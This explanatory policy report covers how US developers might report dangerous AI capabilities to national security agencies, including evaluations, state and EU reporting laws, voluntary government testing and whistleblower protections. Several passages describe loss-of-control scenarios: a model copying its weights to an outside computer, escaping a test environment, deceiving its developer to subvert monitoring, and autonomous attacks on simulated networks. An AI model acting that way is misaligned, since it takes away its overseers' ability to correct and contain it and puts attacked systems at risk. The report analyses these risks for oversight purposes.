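# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities to national security agencies, and the military's role in containing them

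## What counts as a dangerous capability, and who in government could be told?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and some of those tests now reveal abilities that matter to national security. Most of these companies are in the United States, where several parts of the government, both civilian and military, take an interest in such findings but differ a great deal in what they can do with a warning.

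Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can attack a network from start to finish, mapping it, breaking into one machine after another and finally controlling all of it. The model has caused no harm and is still on the company's own servers, but someone at the company has to decide whom to tell. Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Gold (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that Anthropic withheld the model from the public, gave access to a select group of approved organisations and briefed senior US officials on its abilities.

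### The main kinds of dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm. The network attack belongs to the first kind, cyber capability, which means finding and exploiting flaws in software. Skilled people already do this, so the worry is that a model could do the whole job quickly, cheaply and without an expert. US policy has gone furthest on cyber capability. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a category of "covered frontier model" that depends on cyber capabilities alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

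The second kind is help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Here the model only gives advice, and a person still has to obtain materials and do the physical work. The danger therefore depends on "uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

The third kind is loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot easily stop or reverse. For example, a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and try to train its safeguards away. The developer cannot recall a copy once it is on an outside computer. Loss of control is also harder to test for than the other two kinds because it depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and a model that is able to break out of a test environment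 might never try.

### A warning is not an incident report

The developer in the example has a capability report to make, meaning a warning that a model can do something dangerous. This differs from an incident report, which describes something that has already happened. The difference matters because official definitions mostly deal with incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards institute. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formal notice to a designated authority within a set period after an event. News of "capabilities of concern", such as advanced hacking, comes under information sharing,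 which is continuous and runs in several directions. The forum has a stake in this distinction because its members would bear any duty to report, and its slides warn against sharing schemes that trigger such duties by accident. But NIST staff drew a similar boundary. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm that results from its use or failure. Neither category covers a model that could take over a network but has not done so.

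Guidance that NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026 comes closer. As the National Law Review summarises it, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, often with little supervision) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Because the actions must be uninstructed, a model that successfully attacks a simulated network when testers tell it to has not caused a control incident, however alarming the result. It would cause one if it left the simulation unprompted and broke into a real company.

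### How testers find a capability

Released models refuse many harmful requests, but testers learn little from a refusal because the model may still be able to help anyone who gets around its safeguards. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with reduced guardrails, according to the Reuters article *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The testers give the model tools and a set amount of computing power, assign it tasks and count how many it completes.

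The count has to be compared with something, usually human performance. For hacking, testers can estimate how long an expert would need for the same task. For weapons advice, they can compare people who have the model with people who do not. The official method for the second comparison is still unsettled. NIST opened the first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment only on 24 November 2026.

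Finally, someone has to decide whether the result is bad enough to act on. Large developers have written thresholds for this into their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has two levels for cyber capability:

- High: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target.
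- Critical: the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on defended targets when given only a goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, a comparable test for such weapons was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain them and use them.

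These thresholds are useful because they commit a company in advance, but they also leave it a lot of discretion. The company writes the threshold, usually runs most of the tests, and then decides what "significantly" or "reasonably well-defended" means in each case. Two developers with the same result could disagree in good faith about whether they had anything to report.

### A worked example: the 32-step network attack

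The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for almost exactly the situation described at the start. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting single weaknesses. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025.

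In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Two equally able models would fairly often score 3 and 6 in ten attempts by chance, but the success on the second network makes real improvement the likelier explanation. This is awkward for anyone writing a capability report, because the report describes one version of a model and a more capable version may follow within weeks under the same product name.

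Such a result is weaker evidence about attacks on a real company's network than the headline number suggests. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also began with access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's High threshold refers to reasonably well-defended targets, so finishing all 32 steps may not show whether a model meets that part of the definition.

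The test can also understate what a model can do. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker with more money might get more out of the same model. Failures are also hard to interpret. The April version failed on "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the test didn't measure what it could do to the machinery.

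The result is strong evidence that a dangerous capability exists, but weak evidence of how much damage it would do. That seems enough to justify telling the government, though not to settle how officials should respond.

### Who could be told

Several of the possible recipients have recently changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. The Department of Defense has also used the name "Department of War" since an executive order of September 2025, though the Congressional Research Service describes this as a secondary designation. In September 2026 another order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". That order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI system" in a government document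 is not necessarily superhuman in any respect.

The government's AI testing centre, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) told its advisers. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| Recipient | Military? | Role | What it can compel |
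|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (Department of Defense) | Yes | Runs the armed forces and buys AI for them. | Mainly the terms on which its own contractors work. |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Gathers signals intelligence and helps secure military and intelligence networks. | It has no general power over AI developers. |
| Cyber Command | Yes | Defends military networks and conducts cyber operations against foreign adversaries. | It acts on military orders and does not regulate companies. |
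| Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories | No | Looks after the nuclear arsenal. Its scientists can judge whether a model's weapons advice would work. | Secrecy for nuclear weapon designs, even privately produced ones. |
| Director of National Intelligence | No | Coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the President. | It has no general power over AI developers. |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure. | Its binding directives reach federal agencies, not AI developers. |
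| FBI | No | Investigates computer crime, espionage and weapons plots. | Searches and seizures, normally with a warrant and evidence of a crime. |
| CAISSI | No | Tests models under agreements with developers. | Nothing. The agreements are voluntary. |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | No | Runs export controls for the Commerce Department. | Export licences, including by a letter to a single company. |
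| White House | No | Sets policy and directs the agencies. | Action by agencies. Binding a company generally takes a power granted by Congress. |

A developer would naturally contact CAISSI first. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact for testing and says that it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page does not mention loss of control, although the October guidance invites developers to send CAISSI and the NSA voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses. It is least clear where a developer should go if it suspects that a model could escape supervision but has not yet seen it try. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISSI also lacks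 the staff and computing power that large technology companies have.

For a cyber finding, the NSA probably matters more. Its Director makes the final decision on which models count as covered frontier models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights this because the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The agency is also keen to hear from developers, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). CISA is the better route to the people who would have to defend power grids and hospitals.

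Relations between a company and an agency can matter as much as formal roles. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported that in 2026 the Defense Secretary moved to strip Anthropic's products from military work after a dispute over usage terms, while the NSA, which is part of the same department, kept working with the company.

Few of the bodies in the table can force a developer to do anything just because its model has a dangerous capability. The FBI has strong powers, but they generally depend on a suspected crime, and owning a model that could hack a network is not a crime. The Commerce Department is the clearest exception. It placed an export restriction on Mythos and a related Anthropic model on 12 June 2026 and lifted it on 30 June (Rinehart 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). The testing centre, CAISI,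 belongs to the same department, so a company that volunteers a finding to it risks action by the export control bureau.

Secrecy rules complicate the call further. The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do. A person can read it only with a work-related need to know and a security clearance, which is an official finding that they can be trusted at that level. In general, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's test result is not classified just because it is alarming. Nuclear weapon design is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act treats it as restricted from the moment it exists, regardless of who created it, and this could plausibly include a model's output.

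Developers can share information with the government more easily than the government can share it with them. An engineer without a clearance can tell the NSA what a model did, but the NSA may be unable to tell the engineer its assessment. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies. But the benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, and in August 2026 the White House would not disclose what its testing framework contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A developer's uncleared staff therefore cannot check their own results against the benchmark.

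## What does the law require developers to report?

As of December 2026, no US federal law in force requires developers to tell the government that a model has a dangerous capability. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Three states and the European Union require developers to file reports, but mostly about incidents. The federal government came closer to requiring capability reports in 2023, but then gave up.

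### The federal rule that briefly existed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The dangers singled out in the order were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

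In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, including any about test results. The department never finalized the rule. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records, and the proposed rule lost its basis.

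Quarterly reporting would have been slow for models that can improve noticeably in a month. Training compute is also a crude measure, since a smaller model might be dangerous yet exempt. But the scheme had one advantage over the laws that followed. A company above the threshold had to hand over its results whether or not it found them alarming, so it could not withhold a result by judging it just short of "significant".

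### The state laws

The California Legislature acted next with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

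Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies the model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

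All but the last of these require harm. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it under this definition until somebody died or was injured. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill limited some types of incident to cases where harm results and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also contains a duty closer to capability reporting. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They can describe a danger before it has harmed anyone, but they only have to cover risks from the company's own use of the model, and the law does not prescribe their level of detail.

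New York and Illinois have followed the same template. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or obtaining facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. The full statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also allows that office to consider additional reporting requirements by rule, so New York could arguably demand capability reports later without passing another law.

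Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three laws that requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The law firm's summary is not entirely clear on whether incident reporting begins in 2027 or 2028, but a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, gives 1 January 2027.

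### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

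The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code also requires something much like a capability report. By the time a developer puts a model on the EU market, it must give the Commission's AI Office a document setting out the risks it assessed, including cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, along with its evaluation results and the safeguards it chose. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, so they have committed to giving the AI Office test results that no law requires them to give the US government.

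| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
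| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As above |
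| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | State emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Model reaches 10^25 training operations | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
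| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | As above |

In California and New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. A small company with a very capable model that failed to report an incident would break the law but wouldn't risk these fines.

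### Do the reports reach a security agency?

The regular recipients in the table are all civilian bodies, and none of these laws requires them to pass a report to the NSA, the Pentagon or any other security agency. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may" send incident reports to the federal government. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office also has discretion to send reports to other government bodies.

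The two states differ on the quarterly summaries, which matter most for a capability that has not yet caused harm. New York's forwarding clause expressly covers them. California's equivalent clause mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries. Elsewhere, the California law requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This restriction protects sensitive material from leaks, but it also makes it likely that a warning would stay with an emergency agency that may have nobody able to judge it.

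SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so a Pentagon contract that forbade disclosure might override the developer's duty to report to California.

### Rules that reach AI indirectly

Older cybersecurity rules can also apply to AI companies. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects a system holding sensitive defence information, or the information itself. These reports do go to the military. However, the clause covers attacks on the contractor's systems, not what the contractor's own product could do to other people's systems. If hackers broke into a developer's defence network and stole model weights, the developer would probably have to report the break-in, but the clause would not require it to report a discovery that its model was exceptionally good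 at hacking.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 similarly requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties don't bind companies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and postponed the final version to 2026. A large AI developer might well count as part of the information technology sector, but again it would have to report only attacks on its own systems. If someone used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack.

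### The opening case under each law

In the example that opened the previous section, a company's unreleased model took over a simulated network from start to finish, and nobody was harmed. Suppose also that the company is large, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and keeps it on its own servers.

Executive Order 14110 would have required the company to report the test result. Under SB 53, the company has no critical safety incident to report. Nobody has died or been injured, and the model did not deceive its developer, because testers told it to attack the network. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. The company also has no incident to report under the New York and Illinois incident rules.

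California's quarterly summary is the only state duty already in force that the finding could trigger before release. If the company's engineers use the model in their daily work and the company has assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, it must send the state a summary. But the danger in this case comes mainly from what a criminal or foreign government might do with the model, and a summary about internal use could leave that out. The law also does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether testing a model counts. New York's version will raise the same problems from January.

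SB 53 treats a model as deployed once the company lets outsiders use it, even if only a few approved customers get access, as with Claude Mythos Preview. The company must then publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact details to protect national security. Giving the model to outside testers does not count as deployment, because the law excludes access whose primary purpose is evaluation.

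If the company meant to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission about the amount of computing power, but not specifically about the network attack. If it had signed the code, it would have to submit its test results when the model reached the EU market. The cybersecurity rules for defence contractors and critical infrastructure would not apply, because nobody has attacked the company.

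Even a real attack might not trigger a report under the state laws. Suppose the model left the simulation without being told to and broke into a small business, causing $2 million of damage. That would be a control incident under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026. The attack would fall far below California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way SB 53 describes, or if someone had died or been injured. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might well apply.

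### Bills that would change the answer

A Senate bill would bring some of these reports to the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) on 29 September 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) brought it wider attention the following week.

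Senate bill S. 5601 would cover companies that have, or seek, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The Defense Secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations. Contractors would have to describe how they vet staff, who can access the model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days.

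Vincent describes two deadlines for urgent reports: 72 hours for national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days for material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. The Vanguard USA describes the 72-hour trigger more broadly, as "any information, incident or development" that presents an acute national security risk. Depending on how the regulations defined "acute", a contractor that found its model could take over a network might have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, even if no harm had occurred. The Defense Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers.

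Because the bill works through contracts, it would miss any developer that does not sell to the Pentagon on this scale. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026, so a company in a dispute with the department could fall outside the system meant to warn the department. The bill might also make the developers it does cover less willing to share unfinished models. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, suggests that contractors might hesitate to share such models under a separate House proposal for a Pentagon incident-reporting programme, if doing so exposed them to broad reporting of vulnerabilities.

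S. 5601 is a proposal that the Senate has referred to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Parts of it could still become law through the annual defence bill. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes similar reporting language as part of that bill, but this source is only a brief description of a television clip, and it does not show that the language will be in the final version.

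Other proposals would cover developers whether or not they sell to the military. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to expand the incident reporting. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell goes further on capabilities. It would require developers to promptly report "dangerous cyber capabilities", losses of control and failures of safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would cover the opening case almost exactly, but the framework is a policy outline, not yet a bill.

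The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would instead require developers to give the NSA access to a model and information about its safety tests before the model's first release. A developer that found a dangerous capability and kept the model in-house would not yet have to tell anyone.

### What an employee can do

SB 53 protects some employees who disclose risks, even when their company has no duty to report them. They can go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", but they don't have to wait for an incident to occur.

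In the opening case, an employee could therefore take a warning directly to the NSA or the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, since both are federal authorities. It is less certain that the law would protect the employee, because a company that has locked the model down and is strengthening its safeguards may not be creating a specific and substantial danger, however capable the model is. The employee would have a better case if managers were about to release the model without safeguards or had left its weights poorly protected.

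The protection also extends only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who came across the same result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of law. Legislators removed protection for contractors when they amended the bill, and these provisions do not protect outside testers either.

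Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois will also require an anonymous channel, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

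The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal or acquire AI technology, and reports of an "AI violation", which includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. A report about a dangerous capability that the company was already handling well might fit neither category.

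SB 53 limits non-disclosure agreements in California by forbidding developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Elsewhere, federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation. Employees of defence contractors are better protected, because federal law covers them when they tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. None of these laws protects someone who gives the same material to a journalist.

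Classified evidence is much harder to handle. Passing it to someone without a clearance can be a crime, whatever the employee's motive, and a state law such as SB 53 is no defence to a federal charge. An employee should first find out whether the evidence is classified, since a company's own test results usually are not. If it is, the employee can send it through an approved channel to officials with the right clearance and a need to know, such as an agency's inspector general.

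Congress's intelligence committees are another possibility. Under a 1998 law, people who work for intelligence agencies or their contractors can bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the committees. But the law covers serious problems in intelligence activities, such as abuses or false statements to Congress, so it is better suited to reporting that an agency mishandled a warning about a model than to giving the warning itself.

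## How does voluntary government testing work?

No federal law requires a developer to report a dangerous capability, so the government depends largely on developers choosing to show it their models. They can do this under agreements with the Commerce Department, which date from 2024, or through a process that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026. The company in the opening case, whose unreleased model took over a simulated network, could use both.

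### Testing under agreements with the Commerce Department

The company would probably start with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

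According to NIST's press release on the May agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the developer gives the centre access to a model before public release, often in a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that the centre convenes. Their feedback matters because a testing centre can count how many steps of an attack a model completes, but it may not know whether a power company or a military network could withstand that attack.

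The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could, for example, check a model's weapons advice against information they cannot show the developer's staff.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers evidently cooperate, but the number is hard to interpret because NIST's announcement does not list the evaluations, describe their findings or mention any model that a developer delayed because of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

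### What Executive Order 14409 added

Executive Order 14409 created a separate process for cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify under the order, although CAISSI could still test it. The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For the company in the opening case, the process would go roughly like this:

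1. The company asks the government whether its model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The Director of the NSA makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. If the model counts, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
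4. The company and the government choose those partners together. They might include banks or power companies that would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The order's 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. Press reports often describe it instead as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be following it.

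Early access is mainly meant to give defenders a head start. During this period, officials will use covered models to look for ways to secure critical infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. In the opening case, officials could use the company's model to find flaws before criminals got hold of a similar one. That would be a good use of a month, but it would not settle whether the company should release the model at all.

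The order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing applies only to this process. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export powers the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

### How the White House narrowed the order

President Trump came close to signing a stronger version in May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these events and the contents of a leaked draft.

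Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. An unnamed official blamed David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, even though the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

The clearest known change from the draft order is to the period of early access. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that the draft provided for access up to 90 days before release, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. The figures may not be directly comparable, because the signed order's 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners.

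A shorter period had practical advantages. A developer that waited three months would fall behind one that did not, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the testing centre had enough resources to review every model that might be submitted. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, because without it the government would keep getting access through informal channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The signed order at least gave developers a formal process, but it left defenders less time to fix any flaws a model found.

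### The framework that the White House did not publish

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to settle important details that the order left to them, including the threshold for a covered frontier model and the terms on which developers would submit one. On 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies also attended. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself.

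The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. What is known about its contents comes from her unnamed sources and from other news reports:

- It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
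- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the government run the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it. The developer's own employees would have limited access.

If officials wait for a launch-ready model, they test something close to what customers will get. This avoids some of the trouble the UK's AI Security Institute had when a more capable version of Claude Mythos Preview appeared within about a month. But any warning comes late, when the company may have used the model internally for months and will have a launch date to meet. If the limit on employees' access works as Nolan reads it, it would restrict internal use during the review but not before.

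The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange omission on security grounds, because a check before release matters most when the developer cannot take the model back. It leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, although those companies would be unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway.

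Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds, telling Nolan that customters might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", while companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A company that helps shape the rules in private may also gain an advantage over competitors that have not seen them.

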